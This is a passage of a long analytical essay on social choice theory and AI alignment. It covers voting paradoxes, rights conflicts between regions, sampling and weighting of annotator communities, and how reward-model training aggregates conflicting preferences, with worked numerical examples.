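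A rule can also allow several answers by ranking one option above another only when everyone agrees and leaving all other pairs unranked. People in the original example agree on no pair, so the model would present all three responses. Conitzer and colleagues propose rules that choose a few winners for the model to combine into a bulleted list, and proportional rules would make the list reflect the size of each group. This suits advice, but not cases where the model has to choose one action, such as showing a child a web page or blocking it.

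**Answers by region.** A developer who gives each region its own favorite is still choosing a package, such as x for region A, z for B and y for C, from 27 possible packages, and Arrow's theorem applies to packages too. This approach avoids the problem if people care only about what their own region gets, so it also depends on restricted preferences. Each region must still combine the judgments of its own members, including its internal minorities. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily and might conflict with each other.

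### Is universal alignment impossible?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) concluded from Arrow's and Sen's theorems that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible." He argued that no unique voting rule lets annotators train a model while treating them all equally. Arrow's theorem doesn't imply this. The Borda rule treats all annotators alike and violates only one of Arrow's conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Halpern and colleagues explain that ordinary reward-model training already behaves much like the Borda rule. RLHF can therefore aggregate conflicting judgments, though it is still unclear whether it does so well.

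Mishra's example of Sen's theorem doesn't work as he presents it. Two annotators rank three statements about a political party, that it is fascist (1), that it isn't (2), and that its agenda is too complicated for either label (3). One annotator ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that this is inconsistent with unanimity. But statement 2 can win without contradicting unanimity, because the second annotator ranks it first, so the two don't agree that any other statement is better. Sen's theorem is also about private matters, and a statement that every user will see isn't private.

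A single answer still can't satisfy people who want incompatible things, but that is clear without a theorem. *Mission Impossible* (2026) states this more carefully: when groups hold coherent but conflicting moral judgments about the same cases, no single policy satisfies all of them, except in degenerate cases. Under stronger disagreement, aggregation can even produce a policy misaligned with every group.

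If alignment means doing what every group judges right, universal alignment is impossible. However, Gabriel's goal is for people with different morals to accept the model's principles as fair, and people can accept a procedure as fair even when they lose. Neither Arrow nor Sen proved that such acceptance is impossible.

Mishra's practical advice is better supported. He wants developers to disclose their voting rules and align models with particular groups of users. Disclosure matters because, as the 23 ballots show, a developer who kept the rule secret could choose the winner by choosing the rule.

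### When regions care what other regions hear

Giving each region its own answers becomes harder if people care about what the model tells users elsewhere. Suppose most people in region P don't want the model to discuss homosexuality, and most people in region L do. The developer is considering whether the model should discuss it only in P, only in L, or in neither.

Region P would most like the model to discuss the topic in neither region. If the model has to discuss it somewhere, P would prefer P, where it trusts people to disapprove, to L, where it expects people to be led astray. Region L would most like the model to discuss the topic in P, where L thinks people need the discussion more, and would least like it to discuss the topic in neither region.

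| Region | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | neither | P only | L only |
| L | P only | L only | neither |

Suppose each region decides what the model does for its own users. "P only" and "neither" differ only in what users in P hear, so P decides between them, and "neither" beats "P only". "L only" and "neither" differ only in what users in L hear, so L decides, and "L only" beats "neither". Both regions prefer "P only" to "L only", so by unanimity "P only" beats "L only". The result is a cycle. Whichever option the developer picks overrides either one region's decision about itself or a preference that both regions share.

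Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved this in general. No rule that works for all preferences can avoid cycles, respect unanimity and let at least two people each decide even one pair of options. In his original example, a prude and a lewd man have the rankings of P and L over which of them, if either, will read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The proof doesn't use independence, so rules that escape Arrow's theorem by dropping that condition don't escape Sen's. The website Mapping Ignorance describes a later extension by the philosopher Hun Chung, who showed that the conflict can persist even if people understand and describe the same events differently.

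List describes a common reply, that the preferences in such cases are meddlesome. If the developer counts only what each region wants for its own users, P prefers "L only" to "P only" because the model is then silent in P, and L prefers it because the model then speaks in L. This reverses the shared preference and removes the cycle. A developer could do this by asking annotators only about their own region.

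But a preference about another region isn't always meddling. People in P may worry that their children will come across material meant for L, and they have a stake in that. Someone in L may want gay teenagers in P to know how to avoid HIV, but that is a matter of basic rights and shouldn't depend on L's votes. The developer can safely discount P's opinion of what adults in L should hear.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard gave a different reply in 1974, arguing that people can waive a right when using it would leave them worse off. Suppose P uses its right to replace "P only" with "neither". L will then use its own right to replace "neither" with "L only", which P likes least. P is better off waiving its right and accepting "P only", which both regions prefer to "L only".

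This bargain would be a strange policy for a chatbot, because the model would discuss the topic in P, where most people want silence, but not in L, where most people want discussion. Once the model had gone silent in L, the majority in P would be tempted to go back on the deal. The majorities would also be trading away rights that belong to other people. A man can waive his own right to read a novel, but a majority in L can't waive a gay teenager's access to health information in return for influence over P.

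Other critics object to how Sen formalized rights. One alternative treats a right as a freedom to act that carries no power over a collective ranking. Each region sets its own default. P turns the topic off, L turns it on, and the outcome is L only. This gives up unanimity, since both regions would have preferred P only. But they agree because each wants to control what the other's users hear, which is a poor reason to overrule either of them. P's setting should still cover only what the model brings up unprompted.

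### Approved principles can contradict each other

Developers who collect votes on principles instead of responses face a related problem. Suppose three panels vote on these statements:

- Custom: "The model should follow local custom when it gives family advice."
- Link: "If the model should follow local custom, it should tell users in region C to seek their parents' agreement before taking a job abroad."
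- Advice: "The model should tell users in region C to seek their parents' agreement before taking a job abroad."

| Panel | Custom | Link | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every panel is consistent. Panel 2 doesn't think the model should follow custom. Panel 3 thinks it should, but believes the custom in region C concerns marriage rather than jobs. Yet the majority has approved two principles that together require the advice, and rejected the advice itself.

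Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule doesn't remove it if the rule must accept any consistent judgments from voters, treat all voters equally and treat all statements alike, meaning that the same pattern of votes gives the same result for every statement. When the statements are linked as they are here, no such rule always returns a complete and consistent set of judgments.

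Two contradictory statements can't both win a majority, because at least one person would have to vote for both. Majority voting can approve inconsistent statements only when there is a set of at least three that can't all be true together, although any two of them can. A constitution with dozens of principles could easily contain such a set.

The model gives y if the developer lets the panels vote on Custom and Link and deduces the advice from the results, but not if the panels vote on the advice directly. Whoever chooses which statements go to a vote therefore decides the result. Requiring more than two thirds support would prevent contradictions among any three statements, since fewer than a third of the voters would reject each one, so at least one voter would accept all three. But none of the statements above has that much support, so the constitution would give no guidance on the matter.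 If the developer adopted the majority's judgments unchanged and drew principles at random during training, as in Constitutional AI, some critiques would push the model toward y and others away from it.

### Why a region may exaggerate

The discussion so far assumes that annotators report what they really think, but they sometimes have a reason not to. Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved this in the 1970s. If a rule always picks a single winner from at least three options, each of which can win, then either the rule has a dictator or somebody can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking.

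The original 100 annotators could do this under the Borda rule, which, with three options, gives a response two points for each first place and one for each second place. Honest rankings give z 130 points, x 102 and y 68, so region A's favorite loses despite its majority. Now suppose that 30 of region A's annotators falsely put z last. The totals become 102 for x, 100 for z and 98 for y, and x wins. Nobody has changed their order of x and z, so the result also violates independence. The tactic is risky, because if all 51 of region A's annotators tried it, the response they like least, y, would win with 119 points.

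Evaluators can exaggerate more simply when they give ratings. In an example by Conitzer and colleagues, two evaluators give a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the developer averages the ratings, the third evaluator can report 0 instead of 3 and lower the score from 5 to 4, closer to what they think it should be. The median would be 6 either way, so they would gain nothing by lying. But the median also ignores how far the dissenter is from the others, so a region with an unusual judgment loses most of its influence along with its ability to exaggerate.

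In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) look for ways of aligning a model that never reward lying. They assume that the value a person places on a response is a weighted sum of its features, and that these values add up across prompts. One method that works turns each person's report into a vote for one of the two responses in every pair, then combines the votes using a rule such as majority choice. Overstating how much one cares has no effect because the method uses only which response each person prefers. Another method picks one participant at random and follows that person's preferences. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out these methods because the first relies on restricted preferences and the second on chance.

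With a majority vote on every pair, a persistent minority would lose nearly every time and couldn't win even the few questions it cares about most. A random draw would instead give a region with 19% of the participants a 19% chance of being followed. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model can reproduce the average effect of such a draw, so the developer wouldn't have to rely on a single draw.

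The risk of strategic reporting depends on who is reporting. A crowdworker who rates a few dozen responses seldom knows enough about the other annotators to gain from lying, but a government or religious organization that coordinates hundreds of submissions might. Conitzer and colleagues note that people have less incentive to manipulate a vote if they don't know the rule or the other voters' preferences, although a developer can't rely on keeping either secret. Keeping the rule secret would also conflict with Mishra's call for disclosure. The developer could publish the rule in advance and keep each region's answers private until every region has submitted.

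## How should regions and communities be sampled and weighted?

Region A won the majority vote on the job abroad because 51 of the 100 annotators lived there. A developer therefore partly determines the result when deciding whom to ask and how much each answer counts, before applying any aggregation rule.

### Small communities in large samples

Suppose a developer wants to know how many people prefer y to x, and recruits 1,000 people in proportion to population. A community that makes up 1.5% of the population supplies about 15 of them. If a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen people prefer y, the usual 95% margin of error is

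$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With opinion evenly split, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the whole sample and about 25 for the 15 people. If 8 of the 15 prefer y, the true share of their community that prefers it could be from about 28% to 79%, so the developer can't tell which response the community prefers.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. Reducing it to 10 points takes 96 members of the community, and a proportional sample would need 6,400 people to include that many. OpenAI's 2025 survey averaged about 53 people per country, which gives a margin of 13 or 14 points for a typical country and a larger one for any community within it. The formula also assumes random selection. If the people who sign up for crowdwork differ from their neighbors, recruiting more of them doesn't remove the resulting error.

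The standard remedy is to oversample the small community and then reweight. The developer recruits 200 people from it and 800 from everywhere else, which cuts the community's margin of error from 25 points to 7. To estimate opinion in the whole population, the developer then gives each of the 200 a weight of 0.075 and each of the 800 a weight of 1.23, so that the community again makes up 1.5% of the total. The margin of error for the whole population rises only from 3.1 points to 3.4.

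Oversampling a community and then reweighting its answers gives the developer better information about the community without giving it more influence. If the developer trains an ordinary reward model on the reweighted comparisons, the 200 people move the shared score about as much as 15 would have. The extra recruits are useful only if the developer examines the community's answers separately or deliberately gives those answers more weight.

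### How the sample changes which model wins

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They encouraged participants to bring up topics that were controversial or related to their values. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

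The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are probably noise, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. The models are long out of date, but choosing a sample poses the same problem today.

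Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew groups from the American participants, found each group's highest-rated model, and measured how much other participants liked it. Groups of men chose models that the population liked less than those chosen by representative groups. Compared with representative groups of 100, groups of 100 white people chose models that the population liked slightly more on average but that non-white participants liked less. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would have concluded that leaving out non-white raters did no harm. No choice of sample could have pleased everyone, because even the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time.

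PRISM has its own gaps. All the participants spoke English, and more than 40% came from the United States or Britain. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on fine-tuning models for individual users, explains that the researchers recruited 300 people in each of those countries to match the census by age, gender and ethnicity. A community that makes up 1.5% of the population would have four or five members in a sample of that size.

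*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a larger successor, uses oversampling. In it, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. The researchers collected similar numbers of comparisons from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics, then reweighted the results to match the census. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those over 54. A developer who balanced the sample only by ethnicity could easily have missed these age differences. But participants chose their own topics, and when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, they declared a tie 65% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence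 of which chatbots people like than of their value judgments.

Petrova and colleagues also used partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate toward the overall average, most strongly where data are scarce. Suppose 12 of the 15 people from the small community prefer y, compared with 20% of everyone else. Giving that 20% figure as much weight as another 15 respondents lowers the community's estimate from 80% to 50%. This is sensible if the extreme result is mostly luck, but if the community really is a minority context, the method makes it look more like the majority than it is. Wu and Bodhwani accept partial pooling for sparse groups as long as researchers state their assumptions. With 200 respondents, the same adjustment would lower the estimate only from 80% to 76%, so a developer who expects a community to differ should recruit more of its members.

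### Panels drawn by lot

Deliberative panels are much smaller than surveys, so chance could easily leave out a whole group. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, describe how organizers usually prevent this. They first invite thousands of randomly chosen people. Only a minority volunteer, and some groups, such as college graduates, tend to volunteer more often than others. The organizers then draw the panel by lot from the volunteers, subject to quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and education. A panel of 40 might need 19 to 21 women.

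Quotas make the volunteers' chances unequal. If few people without a degree volunteer, each of them needs a better chance of selection than each graduate. Some inequality is unavoidable, but older selection methods produced far more than necessary. In one case, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal lottery would have given each a 6.4% chance. A widely used algorithm gave some volunteers a chance of at most 0.03%. Flanigan and colleagues designed a replacement, LEXIMIN, which assigns probabilities to panels that meet all the quotas. It makes the lowest individual chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In the same case, it gave every volunteer a chance of at least 2.6%.

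Even a fair lottery gives a very small community little representation. On a panel of 40, a community that makes up 1.5% of the population is entitled to 0.6 of a seat. The organizers can reserve two or three seats for it, but two or three people can't show how much its members disagree with each other. Quotas also cover only the characteristics that the organizers thought to list.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* applies LEXIMIN to training data. From 1,394 PRISM participants, the researchers drew a panel of 145 that roughly matched American adults on seven characteristics, including religion and ethnicity, and fine-tuned a Llama model on the panel's ratings alone. They trained a second model on everyone's ratings, weighting each person by their chance of being drawn, and a third on everyone's ratings without weights. An AI judge then compared the models' answers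 using 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had helped write. The panel's model beat the unweighted model in 62% of comparisons, while the weighted model beat it in only 52%.

Some of the panel's advantage (62% against 52%) may come from the particular 145 people drawn, only 56 of whom had taken part from the United States. The weighted version trains on the average of all the panels that the lottery could have drawn, so it should represent Americans about as well as a single panel does. The test also measured closeness to principles with broad American support, so it can't show whether the panel helped anyone with an unusual judgment.

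### Candidate responses that hide disagreement

A well-chosen sample is of little use if its members have to choose between nearly identical responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular answers, a religious annotator picks the warmest, and this is recorded as a preference for warmth instead of a preference for a religious answer.

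To find out how common this is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday prompts, each with a default answer from a Llama model and three answers written to differ in values. One set of answers ranged from traditional and religious to secular, and another from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression, which stresses individual autonomy. In every country, the largest group was near the middle, but many people leaned each way. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts in English. Nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular, self-expressive side, in a range that included only 41% of the human scores.

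Sampling the same model repeatedly often leaves out some values. Among sets of four responses sampled independently, 15% contained a traditional response and 30% a survival-oriented one. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write all four responses at once and make them represent diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

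The researchers also tested whether the candidate responses affect what a model can learn. They had an AI judge label PRISM conversations as if it always favored one kind of value, such as traditional values, then fine-tuned models on its picks. With the original PRISM responses, the fine-tuned models expressed that value more strongly than the untuned models only about half the time, no better than chance. With the more varied candidates, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time. The labels were consistent by design, so a shortage of suitable annotators can't explain why training on the original responses failed.

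Meta used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so different people seldom rated the same answers. However, Meta's method still relies on a model to determine what counts as a diverse set of values, and it may leave out views that were rare in the model's training data.

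*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used an existing international values survey instead of recruiting annotators. Language models turned the survey answers of 100 people from each of 20 countries into prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response. This produced about 500,000 comparisons, each built around a contrast in values, but the survey participants never saw the responses they supposedly preferred. A statistical classifier could tell which of five countries a participant came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% using the generated responses, so the conversion kept most of the information.

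The researchers matched each country's 100 people to its population by sex, age and education, but not by religion or ethnicity. A community that makes up 1.5% of the population might have one or two members in the sample, or none. Fine-tuning then removed much of what the sample had captured. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five countries, the models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real cultural profiles.

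### Three ways to weight regions

PLURAL has as many respondents from Zimbabwe as from India. That is reasonable for studying each country separately, but a developer who pooled the data to train one model would be giving the two countries equal weight. Take three regions with populations of 64, 16 and 4 million. Their shares of the total weight depend on the scheme:

| Weighting | 64 million | 16 million | 4 million |
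|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Equal by region | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| By square root of population | 57% | 29% | 14% |

Weighting regions by population gives every person equal weight, wherever they live. The smallest region can therefore almost never change a shared default. If Christiano is right that equal votes suit people with roughly equal stakes, this scheme also gives outsiders too much weight on questions that mainly affect that region.

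Equal weighting treats each region as a party with its own way of life, much as the United Nations General Assembly gives each country one vote. This keeps a large region from deciding everything by size alone, but it also means one person in the smallest region counts as much as 16 in the largest. Minorities inside the largest region have the strongest complaint. A group that makes up 10% of that region has 6.4 million members, more than the whole population of the smallest region, yet gets no share of its own.

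Under equal weights, a group's influence also depends on where borders are drawn. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective in two can increase its influence without anyone changing their mind. If the region of 4 million became two regions of 2 million, its people would hold half the total weight instead of a third. Under square-root weights, their share would rise from 14% to 19%, and under population weights it would stay at 5%.

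The square-root scheme comes from the British scientist Lionel Penrose, who proposed it in 1946 for bodies like the United Nations. He assumed that each country sends a delegate who votes yes or no as most of its people wish. A citizen's vote then matters only if everyone else in the country splits evenly. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, show that if all $N$ citizens vote independently, as if tossing coins, the chance of an even split is about

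$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}$$

A citizen's chance of swaying their region's delegate is about 1 in 2,500 with 4 million voters and 1 in 10,000 with 64 million. Because the chance is a quarter as large in the larger region, its delegate needs four times the voting power to give all citizens equal influence.

The argument fails if people in a region tend to think alike. Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, explain that a delegate in effect represents only the margin of victory, because the remaining votes cancel out. If 64 million people voted by tossing coins, the expected margin would be about 6,400 votes, four times the margin among 4 million. But if a shared tradition typically moves opinion in each region to 60% against 40%, the margins are 12.8 million and 0.8 million, so the best weights, like the margins, are proportional to population.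 Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Don't Work*, found that elections in large jurisdictions are close less often than coin-tossing would predict, and concluded that weights proportional to population are "basically fair."

Życzkowski and Słomczyński reply that correlations differ from issue to issue and change over time, so the designer of a permanent institution may reasonably ignore them. This defense is fair for the Council of the European Union, which they had in mind, but weak for local value judgments, which by definition prevail in one place and not in others. A developer can still use square-root weights as a compromise between weighting people equally and weighting regions equally, but Penrose's mathematics doesn't justify them here.

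A region's weight can also differ greatly from its power. In the example, the largest region holds 57% of the square-root weight. If each region casts a single yes-or-no vote and a simple majority of the weight decides, that region decides every vote and the other two have no power. Życzkowski and Słomczyński therefore combine the weights with a higher threshold, about 61.5% for a union of 27 states. With a threshold of 62%, the largest region would need one partner, but the two smaller ones still couldn't pass anything without it.

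### When regions report only a verdict

Penrose's delegates combine opinions in two stages. Each region first reaches a verdict by majority vote, and the second stage uses only those verdicts. A developer does the same by asking regional partners for "the local view" and adopting the view most of them report.

If each region gets one vote, an option can win with the support of a minority. Suppose three regions have 100 people each, and 51 people in the first, 51 in the second and nobody in the third support an option. It wins two of the three regions with the support of 102 people out of 300, or 34%. With many equal regions, an option could win with the support of slightly more than half the people in slightly more than half the regions, or about a quarter of everyone. The share can be even smaller when populations are unequal. In the example with 64, 16 and 4 million people, about 10 million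 people in the two smaller regions, 12% of the total, could decide for everybody.

Even with verdicts weighted by population, a proposal that most people oppose can win. In an example by Życzkowski and Słomczyński, most people in Malta and 30 million of Italy's 59 million support a proposal, while all 43 million people in Spain oppose it. Italy's delegate votes yes with the weight of all 59 million, so the proposal gets most of the weight although more than 70 million people oppose it.

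Kirsch and Langner note that no set of weights can guarantee agreement with the popular vote. For example, support of 51%, 51% and 0% in the three regions produces the same verdicts (yes, yes and no) as support of 100%, 100% and 0%. Overall support is 34% in the first case and 67% in the second, but any rule that uses only the verdicts must treat both cases the same.

The verdicts also hide each region's internal minority. In the first two regions, 98 people oppose the option, but a developer who receives two yeses cannot know they exist. A developer who trained a separate model for each region on these verdicts would treat a region split 51 to 49 as unanimous.

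If regions pass on their full vote distributions instead, the developer can see that 66% of people oppose the option and that two regions are almost evenly divided. The developer can use these distributions and still give regions equal weight. For example, if support is 40% in the region of 64 million and 51% in each of the other two, the option wins two to one when regional verdicts are counted equally, but loses with 47% support when the three percentages are averaged equally.

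However, adding up everyone's votes can also override local judgments. If support in three equally sized regions is 100%, 30% and 30%, the option has a 53% majority overall, although 70% of the people in two of the regions reject it. Counting one verdict per region would have rejected the option. With the full distributions, the developer can at least notice the pattern and consider leaving the question to each region.

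Even the full distribution of answers to each question can't show whether the same people are always in the minority. If a region splits 51 to 49 on ten questions, the same 49 percent may have lost every time, or nearly everyone may have won about half the time. To distinguish these cases, the developer needs each person's answers linked across questions, as PRISM links them under pseudonyms. In a community with only 15 respondents, such records could let neighbors work out who disagreed with them. The developer could keep the linked records private and publish totals only for groups large enough to hide any one person.

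## What does standard preference training do to minority judgments?

A developer who has sampled every region well still has to turn the comparisons into one score per response. Among the original 100 annotators in the job-abroad example, region A's 51 rank the responses, from best to worst, x (decide for yourself), z (both views), y (seek your parents' agreement first). Region B's 30 rank them z, y, x, and region C's 19 rank them y, z, x. In head-to-head votes, x beats each of the others by 51 to 49, but ordinary reward-model training gives z the highest score.

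### Why the compromise gets the highest score

Suppose the developer has plenty of comparisons, shows annotators every pair equally often and lets the reward model give each response any score at all. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of annotators who prefer response $i$ to response $j$, let $r_i$ be the score of response $i$, and let $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the Bradley-Terry curve that turns a difference in scores into a predicted share. Training looks for the scores that minimize the loss

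$$L = -\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The loss is small when the scores predict the annotators' picks well. At the minimum, its derivative with respect to every score is zero:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \left[\sigma(r_i - r_j) - p_{ij}\right] = 0$$

So for each response, the predicted shares add up to the same total as the real shares. Dividing that total by the number of rivals gives the response's Borda score, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a random rival. If we also count a comparison of each response with itself as an even split, the predicted total is the same increasing function of the fitted score for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score.

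In the example, z wins 49% of the votes against x and 81% against y, for a Borda score of 0.65. The score of x is 0.51, and that of y is 0.34. The fitted scores put z ahead of x by 0.39 and x ahead of y by 0.47, which leads to these predictions:

| Comparison | Annotators who agree | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| z over x | 49% | 60% |
| z over y | 81% | 70% |
| x over y | 51% | 62% |

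The model predicts each response's average correctly but mispredicts every comparison between two responses. It even predicts that most people prefer z to x, although 51 of the 100 prefer x.

Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in a tournament. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

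The Borda rule gives some minorities a better outcome than majority rule does. Region B gets its favorite with only 30 annotators, and region C gets its second choice instead of its last. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) presents a similar case as a defect. Three of five people like blue best, but red wins by 7 points to 6 because those three put red second and the other two put blue last. The paper calls this result counterintuitive, and it is if one expects the majority to win, but the two people who put blue last would probably not see it as a defect.

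However, a minority benefits only if the majority finds the minority's favorite answer tolerable. Region A ranks y last, so y does badly however strongly region C supports it. Halpern and colleagues say the rule favors broadly acceptable answers over polarizing ones, and they report the classic complaint that it favors bland ones. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this could explain why some models feel like "the safe average" even without explicit safety tuning. Many questions also have no compromise answer. If the model can only answer or refuse, the Borda rule is the same as majority rule, and a persistent minority loses every time.

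### What a single score hides

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't given to the reward model as input, such as the annotator's region or income. They imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most of the customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

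Suppose including the information slightly annoys 80 of 100 customers, lowering each one's satisfaction by one point, but raises the satisfaction of each of the other 20 by 50 points. The total loss would be 80 points and the total gain 1,000. But the training data contain only an 80 to 20 vote against including it, and no method that uses only such votes can reliably recover how much each person cares.

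With more than two responses, each annotator adds to a response's Borda score the share of the other responses that they like less. Someone in region C adds 1 to y's score, a half to z's and nothing to x's, whether they find x mildly unwise or deeply offensive. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking still matches the ranking by average satisfaction if people's opinions of every response are spread around its average value in the same way, and independently. Random errors by annotators may well meet those conditions. Local value judgments usually won't, because regions disagree much more about x and y than about z.

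Counting how strongly people feel would have its own risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Asking people how much they care would also give them a reason to exaggerate.

Their own proposal, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model had no information about which criterion applied to which comparison. On jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into misbehaving, a standard reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one 4% of the time if trained only on the harmlessness comparisons, and 25% of the time if trained on both kinds. The new method detected the conflict between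 the two criteria. In one version, the features of a response explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined.

A developer could use the same method to find responses on which annotators disagree, even without knowing who they are or where they live. Deciding how to handle the disagreement is harder. The researchers judged each response by the bottom of its range, which in their best version cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13% and barely affected accuracy on helpfulness. In the example of the job abroad, this would favor z even more strongly, since z is nobody's last choice while x and y are each the last choice of about half the annotators. This caution protects people from answers they hate, but makes it harder for region C to get the answer it wants.

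### Recording only the majority's pick

If several annotators judge the same pair, the developer can replace their votes with a single label for the majority's pick before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent projects do this deliberately and treat the disagreement as noise. In the example, the majority picks x over z, x over y and z over y, so the reward model ranks x first with two wins, z second with one and y last with none. This ranking follows the Copeland rule, which orders options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win.

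So x replaces z in first place even though no annotator has changed their mind. The result also becomes sensitive to small changes. If two people moved from region A to region B and adopted its ranking, z would beat x by 51 to 49 and take first place. With the full votes, the same move would raise z's Borda score only from 0.65 to 0.66.

Majority labels also record a vote of 51 to 49 the same way as a vote of 100 to 0, so the reward model treats the majority's choice as unanimously preferred. If the labels are perfectly consistent, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between the reward model's scores grow. The gaps stay finite only if training penalizes large scores or stops early.

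Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, recommend labeling each pair of answers with the majority's choice when several people have judged it. They prove that the reward model then gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner, the answer that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, if one exists. Ordinary training on split votes doesn't guarantee this. The change helps if the aim is to follow the majority, but a minority's favorite answer loses the chance to win by being everyone else's second choice.

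Xiao and colleagues also observe that developers usually have each comparison labeled by at most one person. They prove that the reward model will then find the Condorcet winner in the recorded labels, and suggest that this explains why RLHF works well in practice. But one person's label isn't a majority judgment. If the developer asks a different randomly chosen annotator about each of the three pairs, the recorded labels make x the winner only 26% of the time, z 40% and y 9%, and otherwise form a cycle. Over thousands of similar prompts, a shared reward model will be trained on region A's picks mixed with everyone else's in about their true proportions, so the result should be closer to the Borda rule than to the Copeland rule.

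Another option is to discard comparisons on which annotators disagree. Bao and colleagues criticize this because it teaches models to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist. If the developer kept only pairs with at least 60% agreement, both comparisons involving x would disappear, leaving only the 81 to 19 vote for z over y. This would remove Region C's judgments against x, which nearly half the annotators share, and keep the comparison on which Region C is most isolated.

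### How strong optimization magnifies a small lead

The scores affect users only after the developer trains the model to earn higher ones. With two responses and a 51 to 49 split, strong optimization turned a tiny lead into near-certainty. The same thing happens to the compromise. Suppose the earlier policy produces x, y and z equally often, and the developer uses the scores fitted to the full votes. The frequency of each response depends on $\beta$, the strength of optimization:

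| $\beta$ | z | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| 3 | 72% | 22% | 5% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | 0.02% |

At $\beta = 10$, the model gives region C's preferred answer in fewer than 1 in 5,000 conversations, although 19% of annotators ranked it first. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) describes the limiting case, in which a fully optimized model always gives the response with the best average rank, even if a different response would beat every other one in a head-to-head vote.

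Gentle optimization preserves more variety, but it doesn't reproduce the annotators' opinions either. At $\beta = 1$, the model gives z nearly half the time, though only 30% of annotators rank it first, and gives x a third of the time, though 51% rank it first. According to Xiao and colleagues, RLHF can match the overall preferences if those preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, but they prove that it fails a separate fairness condition across groups with conflicting preferences.

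A developer can't protect minorities just by choosing a low $\beta$, because the same setting normally applies to every prompt. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a correct answer or an invented one, and 95% of annotators prefer the correct one. At $\beta = 1$, the trained model still invents an answer 5% of the time. At $\beta = 3$, it does so about once in 7,000 answers, but a response that 30% of annotators prefer to its only rival appears just 7% of the time. Raising $\beta$ reduces both mistakes and minority views because the reward model gives lower scores to responses that most annotators rejected, whatever their reason.

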